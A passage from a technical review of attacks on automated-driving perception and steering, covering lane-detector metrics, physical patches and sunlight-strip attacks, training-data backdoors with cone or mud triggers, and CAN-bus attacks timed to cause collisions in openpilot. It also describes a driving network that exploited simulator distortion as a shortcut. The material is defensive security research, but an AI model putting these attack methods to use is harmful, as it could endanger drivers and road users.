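Lₜ is the car's sideways position in frame t, and Cₜ is the lane centre's sideways position at the same point along the road. T_E is the length of the drive, set to 20 frames, or one second.

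This measure requires a simulated drive for every score, which is too slow to repeat throughout a network's training. The second, per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD), needs only one camera image. The simulated car steers by the detected lines for a single frame and by the true lane centre after that:

PSLD = (1/T_p) max |L̃ₜ − Cₜ|, for 1 ≤ t ≤ T_p

L̃ₜ is the car's position in this shortened simulation, which lasts T_p frames. PSLD estimates how far one detection pushes the car before correct steering brings it back.

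To compare these measures with the usual scores, Sato and Chen labelled the lane lines by hand in 2,000 frames from 100 one-second drives. They then attacked the same four detectors with patches 3.6 m wide and 36 m long.

| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Deviation without attack | Accuracy under attack | Deviation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| Ultra Fast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
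| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |

Without an attack, SCNN was 15 percentage points more accurate than PolyLaneNet, but the car drove no better with it, and the distance the car strayed varied by no more than 3 cm across the four detectors. Under attack, the car strayed least with PolyLaneNet, although PolyLaneNet had the second-lowest accuracy.

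Sato and Chen also calculated how closely each detector's accuracy and F1 correlated with deviation across drives. Without an attack, the correlations lay between −0.55 and −0.65. Because deviation is an error, these negative values mean that the car tended to stay closer to the lane centre in drives with higher scores. The usual scores are therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary driving for a given detector. Sato and Chen instead read the negative values as a conflict and warned that progress on the benchmark may have made driving worse.

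Under attack, accuracy scores correlated only weakly with how far the car strayed. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.08, so the scores explained at most 8 per cent of the variation and give developers almost no help in choosing a detector that resists attacks.

PSLD did much better, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 under attack and 0.38 to 0.93 without one. The high values under attack are probably due in part to the method, because each calculation starts from the position the attacked car has already reached. Measuring the detector's average error in metres on the road instead of pixels still gave an average correlation of only 0.29 with the deviation under attack, because large errors at distant points dominate the average but affect the steering less.

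A more recent safety score, *EPSM* (2025), also averages the sideways error over near and far points. It compares the average with a threshold based on the widths of the lane and the vehicle. If the average exceeds the threshold, the score also depends on how fast the car might hit oncoming traffic. This is a useful addition because Sato and Chen's measures leave out crash severity. But over the first 50 m, the harmless parallel shift and the dangerous false bend from the start of this section both average about 0.4 m, so the average cannot distinguish them.

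### Attacks that fail in a complete system

Few researchers checked for such effects. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of AI in automated vehicles, listed 63 attacks and defences. Researchers had tested only 16 of them (25.4 per cent) in a complete driving system. For object detection by camera, the most popular target, the share was 7.4 per cent. In drone research, by contrast, almost all attack papers included such a test. Lane detection was an exception, since both attack papers on it in the survey, by Sato and colleagues and by Jing and colleagues, also tested the steering.

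Testing the whole driving system can give a very different result from testing the detector alone, as a study of stop signs shows. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with patterns from earlier attacks meant to hide the signs from a camera. They filmed the signs from a range of distances and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then applied these rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The most effective attack hid the sign 71.2 per cent of the time, but none of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs at each speed.

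The attacks mostly worked at distances where they did not affect whether the car could stop in time. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to brake, and in one attack the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 m. A camera that records 20 frames a second takes seven pictures over those 5 m, so if the misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all seven would be less than one in ten million. The tracker also stores detected signs, so a few detections are enough.

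Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the tracker, which raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. The original attacks had therefore failed because of their design, and a complete system offers no general protection. Road patches designed for a single frame had often failed for a similar reason.

An open-loop test can thus show that a detector makes a certain error and how often it does so on a given set of images, but not how far the car would move. A closed-loop simulation includes the controller's corrections and the changing view, and researchers can repeat it often enough to calculate a success rate. The reliability of that rate depends on how accurately the simulation models the camera, car and light.

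A road test includes effects that nobody thought to simulate. But it is expensive and dangerous, so it usually consists of a few runs at one site. These can prove that a failure is possible, but they rarely show how likely it is. A road test also covers only the components used in it. Sato and colleagues' trials with the Camry, for example, left out the camera and the network.

### Strips of sunlight

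Lane detectors can also fail without an attack. The LanEvil benchmark tests them on natural illusions, such as shadows and cracks in the road. An attacker could create such an illusion deliberately, and a natural-looking one would be hard to recognise as an attack.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* describes the Negative Shadow attack, which uses sunlight to imitate lane lines. The researchers placed a canopy with two long slots beside a road. The canopy shades the road, except for two bright strips where light falls through the slots. The attacker can put the canopy on private land and never has to touch the road.

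The researchers first ran an open-loop test on three detectors, including CLRerNet. Strips misled all three if they were about as wide as lane lines, more than 10 m long and within 15 degrees of the real line's direction. Of 2,000 different strips, 11 to 20 per cent produced a false line, depending on the detector.

When the researchers removed the contrast between these strips and the surrounding shadow, 84 to 99 per cent of the false lines disappeared. The same change to ordinary road nearby removed only 1.5 to 18 per cent. This is good evidence that the contrast causes the error. The researchers believe the weakness lies in a processing step that removes shadows, but they concede that the experiment does not isolate such a step. A bright strip shaped like a lane line may also mislead a detector that has no such step.

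For the closed-loop test, openpilot was connected to the CARLA driving simulator. The strips were meant to make the car miss a left turn, drive into an oncoming car or run off the road. A single strip never caused any of these, although the software mistook it for a lane line. The car still had the kerb or a real line to follow and returned to its lane. It left the real lane only when there was a second strip parallel to the first, and then drove between the strips.

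The success rate rose with the length of the strips. With 35 m strips, it averaged 93.3 per cent over the three situations and five speeds from 10 to 60 mph, which corresponds to 14 of the 15 combinations. The car rarely ran off the road below 35 mph.

The researchers also built a miniature road, 1.65 m long, and used magnets to move comma.ai's camera device, the Comma 3X, along it by hand. In dim light of 40 lux, the software first mistook a strip for a lane line after 63.5 cm. At 757 lux, it did so after 10 cm. This was another open-loop test, because the steering could not affect the device's movement. It confirmed that the software mistakes the strips for lane lines when it uses a real camera, and does so sooner when the strips are brighter.

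### The drive in a real car

For the road test, the researchers installed a Comma 3X in a 2022 Honda Civic and drove it on a private site. The canopy hung 2.95 m above the ground and produced strips about 18.5 m long and 14 cm wide. The software mistook the left strip for a lane line, then the right one too. The car steered between them and hit cardboard barriers. Unlike the trials with the Camry, this test covered the whole chain, from a physical pattern on the ground to the movement of a full-sized car.

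However, the test conditions were far from those on a public road. The painted lane was 1.6 m wide, so the Civic, at about 1.8 m, could not have fitted between the real lines. The study does not report the car's speed, the number of runs, or any comparison drive without the strips.

The software also affects what the result means. The tests with the car, the simulator and the miniature road all used openpilot 0.9.5. The researchers explain the swerve by the classic chain, in which the software detects two false lines and steers for the middle. Version 0.9.5 probably did not steer this way, because openpilot had most likely stopped using lane lines for steering by then.

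*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* is not evidence against this, because it relies on the lane lines that openpilot displays, and openpilot can display lines without steering by them.

If 0.9.5 ignored the lane lines, the strips must have changed the predicted path directly. That would make the result more important, because an attacker could still mislead the car even after the developers removed lane lines from the planner. It would also make the cause less certain, because the network might have reacted to the strips, the edge of the shadow or the unusually narrow lane. A drive past the same canopy without slots would have helped separate these explanations.

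### Would anyone notice the strips?

Sixty people watched simulated driving videos and pressed a key whenever something seemed abnormal. In clear-day videos, they pressed it in only 20 per cent of trials with the strips, compared with 14 per cent without them. On a wet road with the strips, they pressed it in 15 per cent of trials.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier researchers' own judgement that their marks were unobtrusive. But the car in the attack videos drove at only 8 to 10 km/h and never swerved. The study tested whether people notice the pattern, not whether they would take over in time.

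The weather limits the attack more than the risk of discovery does. Using five years of sunlight data from five US cities, the researchers calculated that the sun would be bright enough and at a suitable angle for about 2 to 4 per cent of daylight hours with a canopy 5 m above the ground, and about 9 to 17 per cent with one at 10 m. An attacker can predict the sun's angle but not the clouds, and also needs a suitable property next to the road.

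As with the road patches, simple image filters gave little protection. The strongest JPEG compression removed 39 to 45 per cent of the false lines but visibly damaged the image. Reducing the number of brightness levels removed at most about 18 per cent, and adding noise or blurring removed almost none. These figures count false lines in single images. One false line was not enough to move the simulated car, so a filter that removed only one of the two might prevent a crash, but the researchers did not test this.

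### Backdoors in the training data

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the network's training, whereas all the attacks described so far mislead a correctly trained network. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a certain kind of traffic cone, to some of the training images and changes their lane labels. The trained network works normally until the trigger appears in a camera image.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tried to make such triggers hard to find. Earlier attacks pasted a fixed pattern into the images or scattered mud-like spots over the road. Liao and colleagues instead used an image generator to add a small patch of mud or a cone that fits the scene, and placed it where changes to the image most affected the detector's output.

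The attack altered 10 per cent of the training images and was tested on four detectors with three goals: shifting all lane lines by 60 pixels, rotating them by 9 degrees, or making the detector report no lines. With the mud trigger, success averaged 67 to 76 per cent on CULane and 81 to 95 per cent on TuSimple, depending on the detector. On clean CULane images, the detectors' accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points, so an ordinary quality check might not reveal the backdoor.

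The physical test used photographs of real cones on four closed roads, taken by day and by night. On 100 such images, a LaneATT network with a backdoor placed 57 per cent of lane points within 20 pixels of the attacker's target. The study calls this share the success rate, but it does not mean that the attack worked in 57 of 100 scenes. Simulated rain, blur and partly hidden views lowered the rate to between 45 and 49 per cent.

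No car used these results to steer, but geometry gives some idea of the danger. With the 1,000-pixel camera, a shift of 60 pixels at every distance moves the lane 0.6 m at 10 m and 1.8 m at 30 m, so the lane appears to turn away from the car by 3.4 degrees. Pure pursuit with a look-ahead of 30 m would respond with a curvature of 0.004 per metre, about 15 times the critical value.

The error would probably be brief, though. In training, the trigger covered about 900 pixels, equivalent to a square 30 pixels wide. A cone half a metre tall appears 30 pixels high at a distance of about 17 m, which a car at 30 m/s covers in less than 0.6 seconds. The backdoor may also respond to the cone when it looks larger or smaller, and a row of cones could keep it active for longer. Finding out would require a closed-loop test.

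The attacker also needs access to the training data and must know the type of network. For CULane, 10 per cent of the training set is almost 9,000 images. Such access is more plausible if the developer relies on public data or outside suppliers than if it collects and labels all images in-house.

The backdoor is hard to remove. Liao and colleagues retrained the network on clean data for 50 rounds, but this lowered the attack's success rate only from 74 to 64 per cent. Removing 400 of the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer lowered it to 16 per cent, but also cut accuracy on clean images from 74 to 21 per cent. A vision-language model asked to look for anything unusual flagged only 6 per cent of the images with cones and 3 per cent of those with mud.

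### False lines in front of a small robot

Small robots are a cheap compromise between simulation and a road test. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) used as its main test vehicle a Yahboom X3, a wheeled, single-camera robot that drove at 1 to 2 m/s. The robot's network predicts a target point on the road rather than detecting lane lines, and a simple controller steers towards that point.

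Each run began with five seconds of normal driving. A projector then cast false lane lines onto the track for eight seconds. Over ten runs, the steering differed from its normal average by 0.274 on the robot's own scale, compared with 0.018 in undisturbed driving. An attack that altered every camera image inside the software had almost the same effect, at 0.272, but required access to the robot's computer. The projector did not slow the software down, so monitoring for unusual computing load would not detect the attack.

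These were closed-loop tests with real light, a real camera and real motors. They support the suspicion from the Civic test that false lines can mislead a network that does not steer by detected lines. But the network was small and trained on the researchers' own track, and the robot's wheels let it move in any direction, so its movements do not scale up to those of a car.

Speed also makes a large difference. At 2 m/s and 30 frames a second, the robot takes a picture every 7 cm, while openpilot in a car at 30 m/s takes one every 1.5 m. A false line of a given length therefore affects far more of the robot's frames and can influence its steering for much longer. Nguyen and colleagues recorded the steering commands but did not measure the robot's path, so how often the false lines took it out of its lane is unknown.

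## 2021–2026: networks that output curvature without using lane lines

In 2019, openpilot's planner blended two lane lines with a path that its network had learned from human drivers, and on a well-marked road the lines almost entirely determined the result. comma.ai has since moved more and more steps into the network. Since 2024, the network has output a single number for steering, the curvature the car should follow, without using lane lines. This removed the curve fit and the blending formula, both of which could turn an error in one line into an error in the path. But a misleading camera image can still change the curvature.

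### The redesign of openpilot

comma.ai's head of autonomy, Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, dates the first network that steered well without lane lines to March 2021. Owners of version 0.8.3 had to switch it on themselves. In July 2022, version 0.8.15 made it the default and removed lane-line positions from all of the driving logic. The network still outputs lane lines, but according to comma.ai's release post *openpilot 0.11* (2026), they serve only for display.

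Lane lines remained in use longer in training. In *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023), comma.ai's founder George Hotz called them the company's "original sin". A simple sensor can measure a steering angle, but a lane line has no clear definition, so someone has to decide what counts as one. Hotz conceded in November 2023 that lanes still had a role in preparing the correct answers for training.

Version 0.8.15 still used MPC to turn the predicted path into steering. In version 0.9.5, comma.ai ran MPC only during training, to calculate the outputs the network should learn, so the network could output a path that the car could follow directly. Version 0.9.6 reduced the steering output to one desired curvature. *openpilot 0.9.7* (2024) fed the previous curvature back into the network as an input, which made the steering smoother in and around bends.

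| Version | Year | Network's output for steering | Steps left to hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7.0 | 2019 | Lane lines and a path | Curve fit, blending, MPC, steering control |
| 0.8.15 | 2022 | A path | MPC, steering control |
| 0.9.5 | 2023 | A path the car can follow directly | Conversion to curvature, steering control |
| 0.9.6 | 2024 | One curvature | Steering control |

Since then, the changes have mostly been to training. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) explains why the MPC had to be removed from training too. Earlier networks predicted where a human would be driving, and that path often starts beside the car. The MPC had to steer the car onto the path, and comma.ai had to tune by hand how aggressively it did so. In version 0.10, a second network called a world model replaced the MPC during training. Version 0.11 trained the driving network entirely on images that the world model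 had generated.

The newest release, 0.11.2, dates from 23 October 2026. For that release, comma.ai announced an optional driving network with a billion weights, which runs on a desktop graphics card that the owner mounts in the passenger footwell or under the seat. According to comma.ai's home page, *make driving chill*, more than 30,000 cars have one of the company's devices.

### Why imitation alone drifts

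When comma.ai trained such a network in the obvious way, by having it predict from recorded video where the driver went, the car drifted off its line in simulation. A driver who is 10 cm left of the lane centre on a long, straight road will most likely carry on straight, because 10 cm does not matter. A network that predicts the most likely human path learns to do the same and never learns to steer back.

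A constant, uncorrected curvature error of 0.00001 per metre, the curvature of a circle with a radius of 100 km, takes a car travelling at 30 m/s out of a highway lane in about 13 seconds.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) compared two ways of training a driving network. A network trained only to imitate drivers passed 5 of 24 lane-centering tests. One trained in a simulator, where its own steering affects what it sees next, passed all 24.

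The simulator teaches recovery much as Pomerleau taught ALVINN, by showing the network displaced views along with the path back. It redraws a recorded drive to match the network's own steering, as in Sato and colleagues' closed-loop tests, and adds random disturbances. The training target is always the path the human drove, so the network now learns to steer back when the car is 10 cm off that path. Engineers call this on-policy training because the network (the "policy") learns from situations its own decisions have produced.

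comma.ai's first simulator warped each frame as if the whole scene lay on a flat road. A later one estimated the distance of every pixel and moved each accordingly. The company's companion post to the paper, also called *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), lists what still went wrong. The simulator had to invent whatever the original camera could not see. Reflections moved incorrectly, especially at night, and other drivers never reacted. To keep such errors small, comma.ai usually limited the displacement to less than 4 m.

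### How the networks cheated

The distortion in the redrawn images also revealed the car's position, because a frame needed no warping if the car was exactly on the human's path and more warping the further it had strayed. The network could therefore infer the car's position from the distortion instead of the road. It drove well in the simulator, but real camera images contain no such distortion, so in a real car it always steered as if it were on the right path and did not correct its errors. Pomerleau's network had similarly relied on the wrong cue when it used a ditch to steer.

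comma.ai's answer in 2021 was to limit what the steering part of the network could know. The company first trained the vision part on undistorted video, with a goal of the form

L = L_path + β D_KL

L_path is the error in the predicted path. D_KL is a penalty that grows with the amount of information in the list of numbers the vision part passes on, and β sets its weight. Information about the bend ahead reduces L_path enough to justify the penalty, but information about warping does not, because undistorted video contains no warping that could help predict the path. comma.ai then froze the vision part and trained only the steering part in the simulator.

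Outside evidence also suggests that it helps to train on recovery examples, in which a displaced car returns to its lane. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained 5 per cent of the weights in Cinque, a shipped openpilot network. They used AlpaSim, an Nvidia simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. Their network scored 0.907 on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out the recovery examples lowered the score by 0.117. In an earlier version, adding direct imitation of the human drives from the training scenes made the result worse by 0.071. Gao and colleagues explain that once the car is somewhere the human never was, the recording is of a different position at a different time.

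### What the world model supplies

A world model predicts what the camera will record next, given the recent images and a movement of the car. In training, comma.ai's version generates the images for a simulated drive and supplies the correct steering for each of them.

A world model that has learned from ordinary driving has the same flaw as an imitator. When the simulated car is off-centre, the model predicts that it will stay off-centre. To prevent this, comma.ai also gives the model images from a later moment of the real drive, a technique it calls future anchoring. These images show where the car ends up, so the model generates a return to that position and the curvature needed to get there. In one of the company's demonstrations, the simulated car is pushed half a metre to the left, and the anchored model brings it back. The driving network in the car has no future images, so it learns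 from the world model's outputs to recover using only present and past ones.

In version 0.11, the world model has two billion weights and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving. A separate network first compresses each pair of camera images from about 197,000 numbers to 16,384. The world model works at five frames a second with two seconds of past images, one second of future images and up to seven seconds of simulated driving between them. One graphics processor generates 12.2 frames a second, so a simulation runs at about 2.4 times real-time speed.

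During these drives, the training software disturbs the steering and sideways acceleration, and varies the delay before the car responds. *openpilot 0.10.3* changed these disturbances so that each simulated drive starts without any, because training in the world model required it.

comma.ai argues that a driving network cannot cheat in this simulator as long as the network is smaller than the simulator. This is a prediction about learned simulators in general, and the release post supports it with no test of cheating. Schäfer expects less predictable errors in the images, which would be harder for the network to exploit. But he also warns that a long simulation can diverge, because each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next and may look unlike anything in the training data.

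### From curvature to torque

At speed v, a desired curvature κ corresponds to a sideways acceleration of κv². At 30 m/s, a curvature of 0.001 per metre requires 0.9 m/s². Version 0.8.15 introduced a torque controller that works with this acceleration instead of a steering angle.

It relies on a property of tyres. In a bend, the road pushes each front tyre sideways at a point slightly behind the centre of the contact area, which twists the wheel back towards straight. The distance between the two points stays roughly constant in ordinary driving, so the twist is proportional to the sideways force. The steering torque needed is therefore nearly proportional to the sideways acceleration that the tyres provide, at any speed. In simplified form, the command is

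u = (κv² − g sin φ) / F + u_f + K_P e + K_I ∫e dt

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and φ is the sideways slope of the road, positive when the road falls towards the inside of the bend. F is the sideways acceleration that full torque would produce. The term u_f overcomes friction in the steering, and e is the difference between the desired and the measured acceleration.

Suppose F is 2.5 m/s² and the road falls by 2 per cent towards the inside of the curve. Gravity then provides 0.2 of the 0.9 m/s², and the tyres have to provide the other 0.7. This takes 28 per cent of full torque, and adding 5 per cent for friction brings the command to 33 per cent. The last two terms correct any remaining error.

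F and the friction differ between cars, so the software can estimate them while driving. For each moment, it compares the torque with the sideways acceleration

a = vω − g sin φ

where ω is the rate at which the car turns. It uses only moments above 15 m/s with gentle steering and no interference from the driver. Once it has at least 4,000 such points, it fits a straight line through 2,000 of them. Ordinary least squares would assume that only one of the two quantities contains errors, so the software minimises the distance at right angles to the line instead. The slope gives F, and the scatter around the line gives the friction. In the version of the code on comma.ai's documentation site, the estimate of F may differ from its preset value by at most 30 per cent, and the friction by at most 50 per cent, which also limits the harm that misleading measurements could do.

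A straight line does not suit every car. In version 0.9.6, comma.ai replaced it with a small neural network for the Chevrolet Bolt and tested the network in a learned simulation of the car's steering.

The controller also has to allow for delay. *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025) added a program that measures how long a particular car takes to reach the requested sideways acceleration, including the time for computing and for the steering motor to respond. The steering did not use these measurements until version 0.10. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 9 m before it responds. On the earlier example's 100 m clothoid into a bend of 500 m radius, the required curvature grows by 0.00018 m⁻¹ over those 9 m. If the system ignored the delay, the car's curvature would be too low by that amount, which is more than two-thirds of the critical error of 0.00026 m⁻¹.

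Some cars still follow the commands better than others. A test that comma.ai added in 2026 requests a sideways acceleration that swings between left and right every two seconds. A Tesla Model Y followed the request closely, while a Kia EV6 could not turn its steering fast enough. As with the older controllers, a car that follows commands well will also follow false ones. At 30 m/s, the critical curvature requires a sideways acceleration of only 0.23 m/s², which takes about 9 per cent of full torque in the example, plus friction.

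### Similar moves by Tesla and Nvidia

Tesla made a comparable change in early 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving. The release notes described a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. They gave little detail about which intermediate results the network still calculates or what checks follow it, both of which matter for an attack.

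Nvidia, which sells computers to carmakers, has published more. Its Alpamayo 1, a model with about 10 billion weights released in January 2026, takes in video and outputs a path and a written explanation of its decision. Nvidia presents it as a teacher from which developers can train smaller models that run in the car. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1 is not meant to run there itself. Lucid, JLR and Uber have shown interest, but for Level 4 systems, which drive without a supervising human.

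Anyone can download Alpamayo's weights, but according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), Nvidia has not released its 80,000 hours of training data or its training method. An attacker could use the public weights as a substitute for a closed model trained from the same teacher. A pattern designed for the teacher might also mislead smaller models trained from it, but this would have to be tested.

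### What an attacker can still reach

An attacker can no longer push openpilot off course by misplacing the last point of a fitted curve or by making one line look more certain than the other. A pattern on the road has to change the network's overall estimate of where to drive, which also depends on road edges, other cars and any other cues that helped in training. A false line may be less effective on a road with many of these cues, but it is hard to predict which ones the network relies on in a particular scene.

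For a white-box attacker, the redesign has removed an obstacle. The MPC's numerical search had forced Sato and colleagues to aim at the path instead of the steering. Since version 0.9.6, the network's output has been the steering request itself, so the attacker can aim directly at

C = Σₜ κₜ

the sum of the curvatures over the frames in which the pattern is visible. The attacker still has to predict how the view changes as the car moves.

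The MPC had also smoothed the steering. In the earlier simplified example, it output at most 7.5 per cent of the curvature of a false bend that lasted one frame. Without the MPC, only the controller and the limits on its commands can soften a sudden change in the network's output. comma.ai trains the network to steer smoothly on ordinary scenes, but not on manipulated ones.

Recovery training could help or harm. If a gust of wind pushes the car aside and the network can still see the real lane, it steers back. But if a false scene makes the lane centre appear to be elsewhere, the same training makes the network steer towards the wrong place. Gao and colleagues' training examples return a displaced car to its line within two to three seconds along a smooth curve. For a displacement d and a duration T, such a curve has a peak sideways acceleration of

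a_max = 5.77 d / T²

Suppose a network places the lane centre 0.735 m too far left and steers the car to that position in 2.5 seconds. The acceleration peaks at 0.68 m/s², less than a quarter of what UN Regulation 79 allows, so a check on the size of the command would not detect the error. The car reaches the lane line just as an average driver reacts.

An attacker can still target the network's memory as well. In version 0.11, the steering part uses two seconds of images, sampled five times a second, so a pattern can affect the steering for up to two seconds after it has left the view. At 30 m/s, the car covers 60 m in that time. An error can also persist after its cause is gone through the previous curvature, an input added in version 0.9.7. KE:SAI describes a related weakness, the copycat problem, as one of two key challenges in training driving networks. A network with information about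 the car's recent motion may learn to continue that motion instead of responding to the road.

The training data for these networks looks harder to tamper with than the data for the lane detectors in the previous section. The training list that comma.ai introduced in late 2025 contains 2,244,680 clips, each about a minute long, from 15,201 devices. To alter 10 per cent of them, the share that Liao and colleagues used, an attacker would need as many clips as about 1,500 average devices supply. Because the correct answers come from how people drove, the attacker would also have to supply recordings of cars that steer wrongly whenever the trigger appears, rather than just relabel images. A smaller share might be enough for a rare trigger, though.

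One defence against road patches no longer works as designed, because these networks don't use lane lines to steer. The defence, by Jiao and colleagues, used a drop in lane-line confidence as a warning and then steered a more cautious path between the lines. openpilot could still compare the lane lines it displays with its steering, but both come from the same image features, so one pattern might distort both in the same direction.

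### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

None of the attacks described so far was tested on a version of openpilot that outputs curvature. The closest is the drive past the canopy with bright strips of sunlight, which used version 0.9.5. That version steered without lane lines, so something at the site must have changed the predicted path directly. The drive and the robot experiments by Nguyen and colleagues make it likely that false markings can mislead an end-to-end model, but they don't provide a success rate for a car on a normal road.

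Online map construction has a different weakness. The networks tend to draw roads as symmetrical, and Lou and colleagues' physical attacks exploit this. An attacker may only need to make the edge that bends away harder to see, and the network then fills in a straight one.

The harm depends on the location and the planner. If the network misses the branch at a fork, a car going straight is unaffected, while one due to exit misses its exit. Where the road narrows, as at the end of a merging lane, the planned path could cross the real edge if the network wrongly predicts a straight one. openpilot's steering uses no such map, so these results are more relevant to companies whose planners do, and those companies may check the network's map against a stored one or other sensors.

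### Camera faults and false scenes

A network that goes straight from image to curvature needs a working camera, and openpilot switches itself off when it detects certain faults. comma.ai's statistics for version 0.8.14 cover 11,557 hours with the system engaged:

| Reason for switching off | Times |
|---|---|
| Wrong camera frame rate | 23 |
| Invalid camera calibration | 20 |
| Camera malfunction | 19 |
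| Invalid estimate of the camera's motion | 2 |

That is one such event in about 180 hours. These figures show how often the checks acted, but not how many faults they missed.

The checks test whether the camera has failed, moved or stopped delivering images on time. With a road patch or a strip of light, the images still arrive on time, the calibration is still correct, and the pattern moves through the view as a real marking would. A strong light aimed at the lens might disturb the motion estimate, but whether the software would detect this before the steering changed depends on how much of the image is still usable.

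### How closely research models resemble production ones

Most research on end-to-end driving uses models that no carmaker sells, and Gao and colleagues' comparison shows how differently these can perform. They tested several of them, along with the shipped openpilot network, in 433 scenes not used for training. A drive failed if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed 4 m or more from its route. The table lists the closed-loop results beside the models' scores on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark. Garage is KE:SAI's own camera-only model with 68 million weights.

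| Model | Open-loop score (out of 100) | Closed-loop score (0 to 1) | Failed scenes out of 433 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 0.349 | 217 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 | 299 |
| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 0.907 | 35 |
| Garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 |
| openpilot as shipped | 80.5 | 0.377 | 247 |

The three models with the best open-loop scores failed in at least half of the scenes. Only Lao Siji and Garage had trained in this simulator, so part of the gap comes from images and traffic that were new to the others. Gao and colleagues also used these scenes to choose their recipe, which somewhat favours Lao Siji. Even so, the results match Sato and Chen's finding that a lane detector's good score on recorded images does not guarantee good driving.

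The openpilot test included city junctions. The shipped network can keep its lane and follow a car, but it cannot turn at intersections. It also received no route and ran without its usual car and controller. The result therefore does not mean that openpilot fails on half of all ordinary roads. Of its 247 failures, 132 came from leaving the road or the route. Retraining changed the weights by only 3.9 per cent but cut these failures to 16.

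A model that fails in half of its normal drives will also fail in many attacked ones, whatever the attacker does, so an attack study has to run each scene with and without the attack and count only the difference. Production systems also add parts that research models often lack, such as a rule that limits speed behind a vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed that rule but kept the same network, the number of scenes with a front collision rose from 15 to 76. An attack that looks dangerous when tested on the network alone may therefore fail on a system that has such rules.

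## 2021–2026: attacks past the camera and the limits that contain them

A road patch has to mislead a neural network frame after frame while the car moves. An attacker who already has access to the car's software or its CAN bus can instead change the numbers that later steps use. The false value lasts as long as the attacker wants, works in any light and can follow the car's motion exactly. The hard part is getting access. *Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, describes two routes in, which are a remote break-in through a connected unit and physical access to the wiring, even if brief.

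If the attacker changes the desired path, the controller follows the false path, and all the later limits still apply. If the attacker instead changes a reading of the car's state, the controller corrects an error that does not exist. For example, if the reported lateral offset is half a metre too far to the right, the controller steers left until the reported offset is zero, which leaves the car half a metre left of its path.

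A false steering command bypasses the planner and the controller, so only later checks can catch it, such as those in the panda or the car's own steering unit. But the controller still receives the true offset and steers against the drift, as it does when a false path starts at the true lane centre. To push the car out of its lane, the attacker has to add a larger error, replace the command or falsify the readings as well.

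### Attacks timed to the driving situation

The same steering error does much more harm when the car is already close to the edge of its lane. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) used this to time attacks on openpilot 0.8.9. The attack software monitored the car's speed, its distance from the lane lines and the gap to the car ahead. It interfered only when a wrong command was likely to cause one of three hazards: following too closely, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane.

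In the CARLA simulator, the car approached a slower one at 60 mph in four traffic situations and from three starting distances. The six attacks falsified acceleration, braking, left steering, right steering, steering with acceleration, or steering with braking. Repeating each combination 20 times gave 1,440 runs of 50 seconds each. A simulated driver acted 2.5 seconds after a warning or an abnormal command, and the attack stopped as soon as the driver did.

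| Timing of the attack | Hazards | Accidents | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random duration of 0.5 to 2.5 s | 39.8% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| Random start, fixed duration of 2.5 s | 53.5% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Chosen start, random duration of 0.5 to 2.5 s | 26.9% | 23.1% | 14.6% |
| Chosen start and duration, smaller false values | 83.4% | 44.5% | 0.3% |

The third strategy chose its start time well but did worse than longer attacks that started at random, so a well-chosen start was not enough. In the acceleration attacks that Zhou and colleagues plotted, those that started before about the 24th second had no effect, however long they lasted. Later attacks had to last at least 1.5 seconds to have an effect.

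A separate test measured the effect of smaller values with the same timing. They cut the share of runs with a warning from 9.9 to 0.3 per cent and raised the share with a hazard from 76.6 to 83.4 per cent. The simulated driver prevented 83 per cent of the hazards from false acceleration when the values were larger, but only one hazard in the whole set when they were smaller. This result depends heavily on the driver model, which reacts to warnings and abnormal commands but not to the sight of an approaching lane line.

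Steering faults were the hardest to stop. A small false steering command to the right caused a hazard after 1.39 seconds on average, and all 240 runs ended in a collision. openpilot's design rule gives the driver at least one second before the car moves significantly, so an attack can stay within that rule and still cause a hazard before an average driver reacts.

The results were very different when the attack steered the car left. Larger values caused 175 accidents in 240 runs, and smaller values caused only one. The road curved left and the car's lane was closer to the right guardrail, which made it easier to cause an accident by steering right. Limiting the size of commands evidently helps when the attacker lacks that advantage.

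Even without an attack, the simulated car touched or crossed lane lines about once every two seconds. A car that held the middle of its lane would have given the driver more time. Zhou and colleagues kept the false values within the panda's limits, but the simulation included neither the panda nor automatic emergency braking.

### Why a limit that allows bends also allows a slow departure

A limit on steering has to let the car take ordinary bends. The drift formula from the first section, solved for time, shows what else such a limit lets through:

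t = √(2y / κₑ) / v

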